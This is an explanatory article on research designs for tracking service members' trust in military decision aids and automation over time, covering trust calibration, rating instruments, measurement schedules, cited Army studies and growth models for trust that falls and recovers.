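# Longitudinal designs for tracking trust in military human-machine teams

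## Why one measurement of trust is not enough

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and at least one machine working towards a shared goal. In armed forces, the machine may be a missile-defence system, an aircraft that can fly itself, or a decision aid, which is any system that gives a person alerts, assessments, recommendations or drafts to use in making decisions. How much service members trust these machines affects whether they use them and how closely they check them. Researchers have mostly taken a snapshot measure of this trust, using a questionnaire at a single moment, usually the end of a session. A longitudinal design measures trust repeatedly to show each person's trajectory, the path their trust follows across all the measurements.

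*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review of research on trust in humanlike agents, found that studies rarely used longitudinal designs, and criticised self-reported ratings for offering "only a fleeting snapshot of a dynamic process". Korsgaard, Kautz and colleagues (2018) had already made a similar criticism of trust research in general in *Conceptualising time as a level of analysis*, noting that theorists describe how trust develops, dissolves and returns, but few researchers have tracked these changes.

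### Two operators with the same score

Suppose a sergeant and a corporal each use a decision aid that marks vehicles in drone footage during a ten-day exercise. Every second day, they rate their trust in the aid from 1 (none) to 7 (complete). The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Day 2 | Day 4 | Day 6 | Day 8 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Corporal | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

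On day 5, the aid missed a column of vehicles on the corporal's screen, and the opposing force drove through the gap. The sergeant saw no serious error all week. If a researcher measured their trust with a single questionnaire on day 10, the two would have the same score despite their different experiences.

If the aid makes a bad mistake on day 11 in front of both of them, there is reason to expect the corporal's trust to fall further than the sergeant's. De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, propose that partners build up "relationship equity", a running balance of good and bad experiences that shapes how they interpret later events. An error may do little harm when the balance is strongly positive, but even a small one may do a lot when it is negative. The sergeant's balance has only grown, while the corporal's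 took a large loss on day 5.

The opposite forecast, that the sergeant will lose more trust after a miss, is about as plausible. The corporal already knows that the aid can miss vehicles and may have worked out when to double-check it, whereas the sergeant has never seen it fail. The paper by de Visser and colleagues can't be used to choose between the forecasts, because relationship equity is a theoretical proposal and they deliberately left open how to measure trust within it. But under either forecast the two operators respond differently, and someone who has only the day-10 scores has to predict the same response for both.

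They may also behave differently if nothing goes wrong. The sergeant, whose trust is climbing, may check fewer of the aid's markings each day. The corporal may keep checking whenever conditions resemble those of day 5, which takes more time but gives him a better chance of catching the aid's next miss.

Two people with the same trust score may respond differently to the same event because they reached that score in different ways. *Human Autonomy Teaming* (Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues) models trust in an autonomous system on hysteresis, the lag by which a material's present state depends on what happened to it before. In research on trust in leaders, *Understanding the change and development of trust* (Dirks, Sweeney and colleagues, 2021) treats the direction and size of change as things to study alongside the level. Present trust may instead already reflect the past, so that the corporal's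 score of 5 includes whatever he learned on day 5. The mathematical models of trust updating partly depend on whether this is true. Even if it is, people may still differ in how far a single error moves them, and a researcher can see that only by measuring trust before and after the error. The corporal's trust dropped four points after day 5, but how the sergeant would respond is not yet known.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

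*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) provides the most widely used definition in this field. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, here a machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the agent's failure could harm them. An operator who can check every marking the aid makes without extra time or effort, or who loses nothing when the aid is wrong, has little need to trust it.

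Reliance is what the person does, such as leaving a task to the machine or acting on its advice. Lee and See use a model from social psychology to connect trust to reliance: beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or may trust what she sees herself more. A crew may also have orders to use a system they distrust. Trust and reliance can therefore change differently over a long study, so usage logs cannot replace questions about trust.

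De Visser and colleagues use a different definition, taken from research on organisations, in which trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The later *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) defines trust as a continuous process of setting and updating a policy towards another agent in risky situations. This usefully includes time in the definition, but it also moves trust close to behaviour, which makes it harder to describe an operator who keeps using a machine while losing faith in it. That is a real drawback when tracking people over months, so it is better to track trust as Lee and See define it, as an attitude.

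Trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should closely match what the machine can do. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues that designers once needed to raise trust so that people would take up new technology, and that they now also face excessive trust. Overtrust, or trust beyond the machine's capabilities, leads people to leave the machine unchecked on work it cannot do. When people trust the machine less than its capabilities justify, they ignore good advice or do the work twice. This is undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust.

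Calibration compares an operator's trust with a system's trustworthiness, and both can change. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a policy paper on military AI from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns against treating the trustworthiness of AI systems as fixed, because their capabilities depend on context and some systems continue to learn after they enter service. If a software update makes the vehicle-marking aid worse at spotting trucks under trees, an operator whose trust rating stays at 5 goes from calibrated trust to overtrust.

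Lee and See add two properties that a researcher can see only by comparing scores. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the machine's capability produces only a small change in trust. Temporal specificity is how promptly trust follows changes in capability. An operator with high temporal specificity trusts the machine less as fog comes in and more as it lifts, while one with low temporal specificity responds only to long-run changes.

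If the aid in the example deserves a 5, both operators are well calibrated on day 10, but neither was for most of the exercise. The sergeant undertrusted the aid for at least eight days. The corporal overtrusted it at first and then, after the missed column, undertrusted it.

### Disposition, situation and learning

A trust score has several causes, which change at different speeds. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, sort them into three layers. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, give a plain account of the scheme:

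- Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or setting. Age, culture and personality inform it, and it is relatively stable.
- Situational trust depends on the circumstances of the moment: the difficulty and risk of the task, the workload, and passing states of the operator such as mood, attention and self-confidence.
- Learned trust comes from experience of how the technology performs.

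For example, on 2 April 2003, a Patriot, a highly automated American missile-defence system, misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq as a ballistic missile. The tactical director ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Because the system was in automatic engagement mode, the order caused it to fire within seconds, and the missile killed the pilot. Investigators blamed the incident in part on operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation".

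Konaev and colleagues trace that trust to all three sources. Patriot crews were relatively young and junior, which they classify as disposition. Training had taught crews to rely on the automation and had given them too little practice in telling friendly aircraft from hostile aircraft and missiles. The situational source was the threat of chemical attack on advancing troops. This classification is debatable, since low rank also means little experience, and the air-defence culture they describe does not fit neatly under any one source. Still, the sources require different remedies, since better training scenarios would address what crews had learned but do little about the stress of a chemical threat.

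A questionnaire on 1 April might have found high trust, but it could not have shown where the trust came from. With repeated measurement, a researcher can begin to separate the sources by asking about general attitudes to automation before first use, recording workload and risk at every wave (each round of measurement), and looking for changes in trust that follow the machine's performance. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) make a related point about theory. They say that models listing the factors behind trust give a static picture, and ask instead how variation in those factors affects trust and behaviour.

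The grounds for trust can also change while the score stays the same. Lee and See distinguish trust based on what a machine does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). A new operator who has only been briefed on an aid may trust it for its stated purpose. Six months later, the operator may give it the same rating after seeing it succeed hundreds of times. Lee and See expect trust based on several of these grounds to be sturdier than trust based on one.

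### Formation, violation and repair

Trust starts forming before an operator uses the machine, from reputation, gossip and experience with similar systems. Use then changes it. Lee and See describe a feedback loop in which an operator who trusts a system uses it, sees it work, and trusts it more. An operator who distrusts the system leaves it off, so she learns nothing new about it and has no reason to change her mind. Small differences at the start can therefore widen. If the sergeant's first trust rating had been 1 instead of 2, she might have switched the aid off on the first morning and still rated it 1 on day 10.

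The strength of the loop depends on the machine. If an aid highlights possible targets, an operator can compare its markings with the footage even while ignoring its advice. With a system that acts, such as an automatic controller, the operator must usually hand over the task to find out how well the system does it.

A trust violation is an event, usually an error by the machine, that lowers trust. De Visser and colleagues define it as a mismatch between how a partner behaves and how much the other had trusted it. The drop in trust therefore depends on expectations as well as on the error. If the machine misses a truck, an operator who expected perfection may lose much more trust than one who expected some misses. Trust repair is the recovery that may follow, or an action meant to bring it about, such as explaining what went wrong. When trust is too high, de Visser and colleagues recommend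 "dampening", which means deliberately lowering expectations, for example by warning an operator that the machine may perform badly in the current conditions.

McGrath and colleagues divide the life of a team into performance episodes, stretches of work that end with a result and some feedback, and the trust left at the end of one episode becomes an input to the next. In armed forces, operators do not fully control this cycle. Konaev and colleagues point out that whether a unit may use a system again after a malfunction depends on safety procedures. If commanders ground the system, its operators cannot see it perform well, and their trust may stay where the failure left it.

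### From one recommendation to years in service

The cycle can run its course within a minute or stretch over years, and different things drive it at different lengths.

| Timescale | What can move trust | Within reach of a one-hour experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Seeing the advice turn out right or wrong | Yes |
| One mission | Workload, fatigue, changing conditions, a run of errors | In part, by simulating a short mission |
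| An exercise of days or weeks | Growing familiarity, breaks between sessions, talk among the crew | No |
| A posting of months | Habit, growing skill, rare failures, software updates | No |
| A system's years in service | New versions, reputation, successive crews | No |

Rare failures are the clearest example of what a one-hour experiment misses. If an aid errs on average once in every thousand recommendations, and its errors are independent, a participant who receives 40 recommendations has about a 4 percent chance of seeing even one error. An operator who receives 50 recommendations a day for 120 days receives 6,000 and should expect about six errors. An experimenter can make the aid fail more often to fit the hour, but participants then learn to work with a much less reliable aid than the one in the field.

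In a short experiment, the researcher can decide when the machine errs and compare people who saw an error with similar people who did not, which is harder to do in a long study. If trust followed one unchanging rule from each recommendation to the next, a researcher could work out that rule in an hour and use it to predict trust over a year. The prediction becomes risky when the year includes events that the hour did not, such as an absence, an update or a colleague's story. De Visser and colleagues therefore define longitudinal teaming as lasting "months to years". Field research on a collision-avoidance system for fighter aircraft has tried to cover that span.

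Military careers often interrupt a person's use of a system. Service members train with a system before they depend on it, often in conditions that instructors control. If every training run goes smoothly, they arrive at their unit trusting a system they have never seen fail. They also go away on courses, on leave or to other duties. While they are away, the software may change even though the screen looks the same, and if the aid is built on a language model, the supplier may replace the model itself. When they return, their trust is still based on the old version.

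Eventually they hand the system to someone else. The successor starts with what the outgoing crew passes on in procedures, habits and stories, which Lee and See describe as indirect routes to trust before first contact. The corporal will probably tell his successor about the missed column, and perhaps how to guard against another, but the sergeant has no such story to pass on. A commander who wants to know how the next crew will treat the aid therefore learns little from the two 5s on day 10.

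## What to measure, how often and when

To see how the sergeant and the corporal reached their matching 5s, a researcher has to decide before the exercise what to ask them and when. The researcher chooses the instrument first because it limits how often they can be asked. For example, someone watching drone footage can't answer twelve questions every minute.

### Questionnaires, single ratings and logs

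The best-known questionnaire in this field is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, published in 2000 and also called the Jian checklist after its first author. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Five express distrust ("I am wary of the system"), six express trust ("The system is dependable"), and the last is "I am familiar with the system". Its developers reversed the distrust ratings and added all 12 into one trust score.

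Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, argue for scoring trust and distrust separately. They pooled checklists from six US Army experiments, whose schedules ranged from 2 to 22 checklists, and found that the answers fell into these two related groups. In one experiment, 20 people worked with an aid that picked out possible threats and learned from their input. Their overall score was significantly lower when they had to complete the aid's reasoning than when the aid filled it in. When the two were scored separately, average trust was 4.5 rather than 5.2, a difference just short of statistical significance, and distrust did not change significantly. A single score cannot show whether people have lost confidence in a machine or become suspicious of it. The split may be partly due to wording, since people often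 answer negative statements alike whatever the topic, but keeping two scores takes the researcher no extra work.

Wright and colleagues found that the familiarity statement fitted poorly with the other statements, and suggest rewording it or testing the checklist without it. The statement causes more trouble in a long study because familiarity grows with use, whatever happens to trust. If an operator's answer to it rises from 2 to 7 over six months and her other answers stay the same, her average across the seven "trust" items rises by 0.7 points.

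A single rating takes seconds. In *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task*, Ficke, Addis and colleagues (2023) wrote an item for a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which participants rate how much they trust each robot to do what is expected of it "from this point on", with five answers from "Not at all" to "A great deal". Because the rating is about future behaviour, a participant who saw a robot fail but thinks the fault was a one-off can still give a high rating.

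*Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two validated questionnaires with a single item in a COVID-19 triage scenario and found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust. That is only one scenario, but it weakens the main objection to single ratings, which is that they miss changes a questionnaire would detect. However, a single rating does not show why trust changed. If the corporal's rating falls from 6 to 2, the researcher cannot tell whether he thinks the aid is inaccurate in general or only bad at spotting columns on roads. A validated three-item version of the Jian checklist is a compromise for studies that need frequent ratings.

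Researchers should use the same measure of trust in every wave. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found that two trust scales measured different things. A researcher who switched between them halfway through a study could mistake the change of scale for a change in trust.

The third option is to ask nothing and record what operators do. *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings*, a review by Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues (2024) for which military pilots judged how well each measure would suit their work, recommended 28 measures, recommended 23 more with caution and rejected 6. Behavioural measures came out best, according to Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. Three of the most useful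 are:

- Delegation: the operator hands the machine a task that she could do herself.
- Compliance: the operator does what the machine recommends or prompts her to do.
- Override: the operator takes back control, even when the machine is working correctly.

Software can log all three continuously without interrupting anyone, but the logs are hard to interpret, especially when measurements are repeated. Ficke and colleagues record how often a participant opens a menu of the robots' results and how fast she answers the robots' messages. They take more checking and faster answers as signs of lower trust. Over several weeks, however, an operator also answers faster because she knows the screen, and opens the menu less because she knows what is in it. On their interpretation, the faster answers would suggest falling trust and the less frequent checking would suggest rising trust, even though practice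 caused both.

### The same people or new ones

A panel study measures the same people at every wave. A repeated cross-section draws a new sample from the same population each time, for instance 30 different soldiers from one brigade every three months.

Only a panel, which measures the same operators each time, shows how each operator's trust changes. On day 2 of the invented exercise, the sergeant rated the aid 2 and the corporal rated it 6. On day 8, both rated it 4. The average was 4 on both days, so a researcher who drew a fresh sample of similar operators each time would probably have reported that trust was stable, missing the sergeant's two-point gain and the corporal's two-point loss.

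Panels suffer from attrition, the loss of participants between waves. If operators who dislike a system are more likely to stop answering, average trust rises without anyone changing their mind. Repeated cross-sections avoid this and cope better with staff turnover. They are enough for a commander who only wants to know whether the brigade as a whole trusts a system more than it did last year.

The two designs also work well together. A researcher can follow a panel and, at each wave, question a few operators who have used the system for just as long but have never answered the questions. If the two groups give different ratings, repeated asking may have changed the panel's answers, or attrition may have changed who is left in it.

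### When to ask

| Schedule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before first use | Expectations from briefings, rumours and similar systems | Everything that use changes |
| At fixed intervals | Slow drift | A fall and recovery between two ratings |
| After chosen events | The immediate response to an error or success | Slow drift, and events nobody thought to choose |
| Before and after every session | Change during a session, and change between sessions | Ups and downs within a session |

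Researchers need to collect the baseline trust rating before team members see the machine work. After even a morning of watching it, team members can only try to remember what they expected, and their memory may have shifted to fit what they have seen. Researchers also need to record whether they took the baseline before or after the introductory briefing, since the briefing itself may raise trust.

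Fixed intervals can miss changes in trust if they are too long. If the researcher had asked for ratings only on days 4 and 10, the corporal would have appeared to slip from 6 to 5, and the ratings would have missed his fall to 2. Ficke and colleagues planned their schedule around this problem. Their mission lasts an hour, and participants give ratings in a pop-up every 10 minutes. They also complete a full questionnaire before the mission, at the halfway point and at the end. A robot makes a serious error, such as missing a bomb that then kills civilians, about 10, 30 or 50 minutes in, depending on the group.

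This plan still has gaps. If an error comes just after a pop-up, participants don't rate their trust again for almost 10 minutes, and by then it may have partly recovered. After an error at 50 minutes, there is time for at most one or two more pop-ups, so the late group's ratings can show how far trust falls but very little about whether it recovers.

Event-triggered ratings close the first gap, if the researcher chooses the events well. Ratings collected only after errors will show trust at its lowest, so some prompts need to follow successes and quiet periods. The log should also record both when an error happened and when the operator learned of it. The aid missed the column on day 5, but the corporal may have learned of the miss only when the opposing force came through the gap. He would have had no reason to trust the aid less before then.

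Ratings before and after each session separate changes in trust during a session from changes between sessions. If the corporal rates his trust in the aid at 4 one evening and 5 the next morning, without having used it in between, something else has changed his mind, perhaps a conversation with the sergeant. A researcher who asks only at the end of each day would attribute that increase to the next day's session.

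Operators can also choose when to rate their trust. Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024), in *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, let 65 people update a trust rating whenever they liked while they commanded a robot arm in a simulated space station, and then modelled what influenced the timing of the updates. The timing needs a model because an operator who has not updated the rating for 20 minutes may feel the same as before, or may have been too busy to report a change.

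For an exercise like the one in the example, a reasonable plan would be to give a full questionnaire before first use and at the end, ask for a single rating before and after every session and a few extra ratings after errors and successes, and keep logs throughout.

### Ratings in the middle of a mission

Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, wanted trust ratings from the same moments as the behaviour the ratings were meant to explain. They developed the Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS), which runs from 1 (no trust) to 5 (total trust) and is collected without pausing the mission. Participants could press one of three keys at any time to raise their rating by a point, keep it or lower it. If they did not, a prompt flashed 30 seconds after their last rating, and a researcher reminded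 them aloud if they ignored the prompt for a minute.

The team recruited 31 adults and analysed data from 28, of whom 11 had served in the armed forces. Each participant flew four simulated missions of 12 minutes, using four or eight drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Software recommended flight paths, switching every three minutes between good ones and poor ones, such as a route through smoke. The team did not tell participants about the switches.

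Participants received 841 sets of recommendations. They checked 81 percent of them before deciding, rejected 96 sets unread, accepted 23 unread and ignored most of the rest. How they responded was significantly related to their latest trust rating, and they accepted sets unread more often when that rating was high. Hartzler and colleagues take this as support for CONS as a measure of trust that predicts behaviour.

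Two problems weaken this evidence. Blind acceptance, which should be the clearest sign of high trust, happened only 23 times. The statistical test also treated 749 responses as independent, although they came from 28 people who each had their own habits. A few participants who always gave high ratings and seldom checked could produce much of the pattern, even if nobody's behaviour changed with their own trust. The next section covers methods that separate differences between people from changes within each person.

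A follow-up study, *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), used CONS in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience directed four uncrewed aircraft against simulated air defences. The system gave a confidence score for whether each radar contact was a real target or a decoy, and the experimenters controlled when it was wrong. Average trust was 3.8 in the two missions where the system was right throughout or at first, and 2.4 in the two where it was wrong throughout or at first. CONS responded strongly to how well the system performed.

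CONS did less well at predicting what people did. Scielzo and Lin also gave a trust questionnaire after each mission, and its scores correlated with CONS at 0.59, so the two shared about a third of their variation. The questionnaire was significantly related to how often participants followed the system's recommendations (a correlation of 0.48), but CONS was not. One possible reason is that participants filled in the questionnaire after learning which of their decisions had been right, so their answers may partly reflect how the mission had gone. Another is that averaging CONS over a mission loses the information about timing that was its main advantage. Scielzo and Lin gave more weight to ratings made soon after participants were told whether a target had been real. This makes CONS more responsive to feedback, but the average then describes those moments better than the mission as a whole.

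In both CONS studies, the experimenters decided when the advice would be bad. In *Trust and Collaboration Testing in Controlled Human-Robot Environments*, Frericks, Kang and colleagues (2024) instead paired participants with a fully autonomous agent in a virtual environment, aiming to promote the collection of intensive longitudinal data, meaning many closely spaced measurements from each person. They argue that technical limits had restricted earlier researchers to agents that could not behave like human teammates, in tasks that were not designed for such teams. Their approach is closer to how armed forces would use such an agent, but it makes trajectories harder to compare because the agent may succeed with one participant and fail with the next. Researchers therefore have to log the agent's actions as closely as they record the participant's feelings.

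### Seventeen Army aviators

The study by Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, 2026) measured both attitude and behaviour in 17 serving Army aviators, who had an average of about 2,200 flight hours. Before starting, they answered six questions about their propensity to trust automation, which corresponds to dispositional trust. They then completed four computer-based trials of about five minutes each, in which they simultaneously tracked a target, managed resources, handled communications and monitored systems.

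The aviators could hand any of the tasks to automation, on their own initiative (delegation) or in response to a prompt (compliance). The automation was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent in the other two, in random order. After each trial, the aviators filled in the Jian checklist. The software logged what they delegated, which prompts they followed and how long the automation stayed on.

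Ranes and colleagues found that aviators with a higher propensity to trust automation reported more trust after the trials (p = 0.047), but neither propensity nor reported trust predicted delegation, compliance or time on automation. Reliability made no significant difference to use either. Use did vary by task, with aviators delegating resource management in 59 of 68 combinations of aviator and trial, tracking in 51, communications in 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high.

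The finding that trust did not predict use is hard to interpret because the study had only 17 aviators. Each aviator has only one propensity score, so extra trials add little information about it. In a simple comparison across 17 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between propensity and use were 0.3, it would matter in practice, but a researcher would detect it with this sample only about one time in five. The link between propensity and reported trust is also uncertain, since the published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from almost no effect to about twice the estimate.

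A small sample can reveal large differences within the same people, such as the gap between 59 and 24 delegations out of 68. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the result for reliability was null because both levels, 70 and 90 percent, were good enough to be worth using. A simpler explanation may be that aviators could not tell the two levels apart in five busy minutes.

They conclude that researchers should move beyond questionnaires towards measures of behaviour. But if the type of task and the workload determine when aviators use automation, as their own results suggest, then a log of use mostly records tasks and workload, and it may be a worse measure of trust than the checklist. It would be better to record both the log and the checklist, along with the workload, because each helps to interpret the other.

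Suppose the sergeant starts accepting more of the aid's markings in the second week of a longer exercise. If her trust rating has also risen, she is probably accepting more of them because she trusts the aid more. If her rating is flat and her screen shows twice as many vehicles, she is probably just short of time, and will go back to checking when her workload drops.

### What frequent asking costs

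The first drawback is that prompts interrupt participants. With a prompt 30 seconds after every rating, a CONS participant could face more than 20 in a 12-minute mission. Hartzler and colleagues report that participants too often ignored the prompts until a researcher stepped in, and that the prompts may have added an unknown amount of workload. Ignored prompts also undermine the method's assumption that the last rating remains valid until the participant changes it.

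When participants tire of filling in forms, some forms go missing. Wright and colleagues pooled six Army experiments. In the four that scheduled two to four checklists, the researchers collected 185 of a possible 193. In the two that scheduled 17 and 22 checklists, they collected 419 of a possible 643, so about a third were missing. The experiments differed in other ways, so the long schedules may not be the only reason, but anyone planning 20 waves should expect gaps.

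People may also stop reading the questions and give stock answers. Wright and colleagues discarded forms with the same answer to all 12 statements, forms whose trust and distrust answers contradicted each other, and, where they had timings, forms completed in under six seconds. In the experiment with 17 checklists, these checks removed only 2 of 111 forms, so people can evidently answer the same questions many times with some care. In the experiment with 22, the checks removed 95 of 308, but that count includes forms from stand-ins for missing participants, so it is unclear how many were filled in carelessly.

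A single rating gives the researcher much less to check. Five ratings of 4 in a row may mean that trust is steady or that the participant is pressing a key without thinking. CONS makes this problem worse because the previous rating stays on the screen and one key press confirms it. A participant whose trust falls from 5 to 1 has to press a different key four times to report it, and may stop at 3.

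Participants may also give dishonest or merely polite ratings. *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) lists social desirability, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of, as one limitation of relying on self-reports alone. A corporal whose commander championed the aid has a reason to rate it favorably, and every extra wave reminds him that someone is reading his answers.

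Asking about trust may change it, and this is the hardest drawback to detect. Someone who must rate a machine every 30 seconds has to keep judging how well it is doing, and may check its work more closely as a result. Hartzler and colleagues attribute the 81 percent rate of checking to a light workload. The prompts may also have contributed, but there is no way to know without a comparison group that received no prompts.

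Researchers can reduce these problems by asking fewer questions and relying more on logs. Heart-rate and skin sensors also avoid questions, but they pick up stress and effort as well as anything related to trust, and Scielzo and Lin lost much of their sensor data because of the F-16 simulator's metal shell. For use in the field, Hartzler and colleagues propose reducing CONS to a choice between trust and no trust. That would be quick, but an operator who slid from complete trust to mild confidence would give the same answer throughout.

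A researcher can also test whether asking operators to rate their trust changes how they use the aid. A random half of the operators rate their trust after every session, and the other half only at the start and end of the exercise. The two groups' logs should be similar unless the ratings affect behavior. If the first group checks the aid's markings more often, the ratings are probably the cause.

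## How to analyse trust that rises, falls and recovers

The traditional way to analyse repeated ratings is a repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether the group's average differs between waves by more than chance would explain. For the sergeant and the corporal, the averages over the five waves are 4, 4.5, 3, 4 and 5. With enough operators like them, an ANOVA would show that trust dipped on day 6. But the sergeant's trust never dipped, and the corporal's fell by four points, while the average fell by one and a half. *Methodological Issues in Analyzing Real-World Longitudinal Occupational Health Data* advises against the method partly because it assumes that individuals have no slope of their own, "which is rarely true".

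Burns and Gerow (2026), in *Response feature analyses for repeated measures behavioral data*, list further limits of ANOVA. It treats waves as categories, so the result is the same whether two days or two months separate them, and it assumes that everyone answers at the same times. It also drops anyone who missed a wave. Suppose 60 soldiers rate an aid in nine weekly waves, and each has a 10 percent chance of missing any given wave. Only about 23 will have a full set of ratings, and the analysis will discard the other 37, even those who missed only one rating.

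ANOVA is still adequate for a short laboratory experiment in which everyone answers on schedule and only the average matters. Few studies that follow a unit for months will meet those conditions.

### A line for each person

A growth model gives each person their own line:

Tᵢₜ = aᵢ + bᵢ × t + eᵢₜ

- Tᵢₜ is the trust rating of person i at time t.
- t is the time since the first rating, so the first wave is 0.
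- aᵢ is the person's starting level.
- bᵢ is the person's slope, the change in trust per unit of time.
- eᵢₜ is the gap between the actual rating and the line.

Two more equations connect the individuals to the group:

aᵢ = A + uᵢ and bᵢ = B + vᵢ

A is the average starting level and B is the average slope. uᵢ and vᵢ are how far person i's starting level and slope are from those averages. The researcher estimates A, B and how widely people vary around them.

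If t counts waves, the best-fitting line through the sergeant's ratings starts at 2.2 and rises 0.7 per wave. The corporal's starts at 5.4 and falls 0.4 per wave. The average start is therefore 3.8 and the average slope 0.15, but the variation in slopes is far more informative than the average. The corporal's line fits badly. It predicts a rating of 4.6 on day 6, when he rated the aid 2, so his e for that day is −2.6.

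Bliese (2022), in *Multilevel Models in R*, builds such a model in steps, using job-satisfaction ratings that 495 people gave three times, six months apart. He first finds that 50 percent of the variation lies between people, which is within the 30 to 70 percent range he suggests is good for studying change. He then adds time, and the model estimates an average starting rating of 3.22 and a gain of 0.05 per wave. Letting each person have their own slope improves the fit considerably. Next, he accounts for ratings close together in time being more alike than distant ones, because ignoring this can distort the significance tests. Last, he looks for characteristics that explain who starts high and whose ratings rise. Older people started higher but changed little, while 20-year-olds gained about 0.1 per wave. In a trust study, propensity to trust automation could replace age.

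The model also pulls each person's line towards the group's, so a few odd ratings do not produce an extreme slope. The resulting slopes can help predict what people do next. Bliese cites research in which the direction of change in job satisfaction was the main predictor of whether people intended to leave.

Growth models are mixed models, but not every mixed model has individual slopes. Ranes and colleagues gave each of their 17 aviators a separate starting level but no separate slope. These levels had a standard deviation of about 10 points on a checklist scored from 12 to 84. The model can therefore show that some aviators trusted the automation much more than others, but not whether some gained trust over the four trials while others lost it.

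Slopes can also differ between experimental groups. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had personal information about the user, from a survey or from earlier conversations, and others had none. After the first day, people whose chatbot had survey information were less inclined to take its advice than people whose chatbot had no personal information, by 0.39 points. But their inclination then rose faster, by an extra 0.05 points per session, which roughly halved the gap by day five. A one-day experiment could not have detected this narrowing.

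### A break at a known event

A straight line cannot describe trust that rises, falls and rises again. Suppose a unit's average trust in an aid starts at 4.0 on the 1 to 7 scale and gains 0.2 a week. A failure just before the week-5 rating lowers it by 1.0, and it then gains 0.1 a week.

| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
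| BREAK | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AFTER | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A researcher who measured trust only in weeks 0 and 8 would report a small gain of 0.3 and miss the breakdown. Measuring every week is not enough if the researcher then fits an ordinary linear growth model. The best straight line through all nine ratings has a slope of exactly zero, so the researcher would report that trust had not changed.

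A discontinuous growth model adds the last two rows of the table as predictors. BREAK switches from 0 to 1 at the first rating after the failure, and AFTER counts the weeks from there:

trust = 4.0 + 0.2 × week − 1.0 × BREAK − 0.1 × AFTER

In week 8, this gives 4.0 + 1.6 − 1.0 − 0.3 = 4.3. The coefficient for AFTER is negative even though trust was recovering, because it is the new slope (0.1) minus the old slope (0.2).

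The size of the drop also depends on the comparison. Without the failure, trust would have reached 5.0 in week 5, so the actual score of 4.0 is a drop of 1.0 from the expected level. The drop from week 4's score of 4.8 is only 0.8, because it leaves out the 0.2 that trust would normally have gained that week. Bliese and Lang (2016), in *Understanding Relative and Absolute Change in Discontinuous Growth Models*, show how to code time for either comparison. If the week count stops at 4 once the failure has happened, the same data give a drop of 0.8 and a recovery of +0.1 a week. Both versions are correct, but a researcher has to say which one they are reporting.

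Their example data come from 184 people who performed a tank simulation 12 times. After the sixth trial, the task unexpectedly became harder. Bliese estimates that scores rose by 1.81 points per trial before the change, fell by 3.17 points when it happened, and then rose by 0.59 points per trial. The fall left scores 4.98 points below where the earlier trend would have put them. The scores measure performance rather than trust, but they follow the same pattern as in the invented unit.

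"Recovery" is ambiguous in the same way. Growing by 0.1 a week, the unit's trust returns to its old peak of 4.8 in week 13. If both trends continued, it would never return to the path it was on before the failure, and would fall a further 0.1 behind every week. In practice neither trend could continue for long, since trust growing by 0.2 a week would reach the top of the scale in week 15.

Researchers can also use time to recovery as the outcome. Burns and Gerow measured it in 14 rats recovering from spinal injuries. Males and females ended with similar movement scores, but females reached 90 percent of their recovery in about 16 days and males in about 31. The size of the difference was uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 29 days. A trust researcher could similarly count the weeks until each operator regains 90 percent of their pre-failure rating. Operators who have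 not recovered by the end of an eight-week study should stay in the analysis, recorded as "longer than eight weeks", because leaving them out would make the average recovery look too fast.

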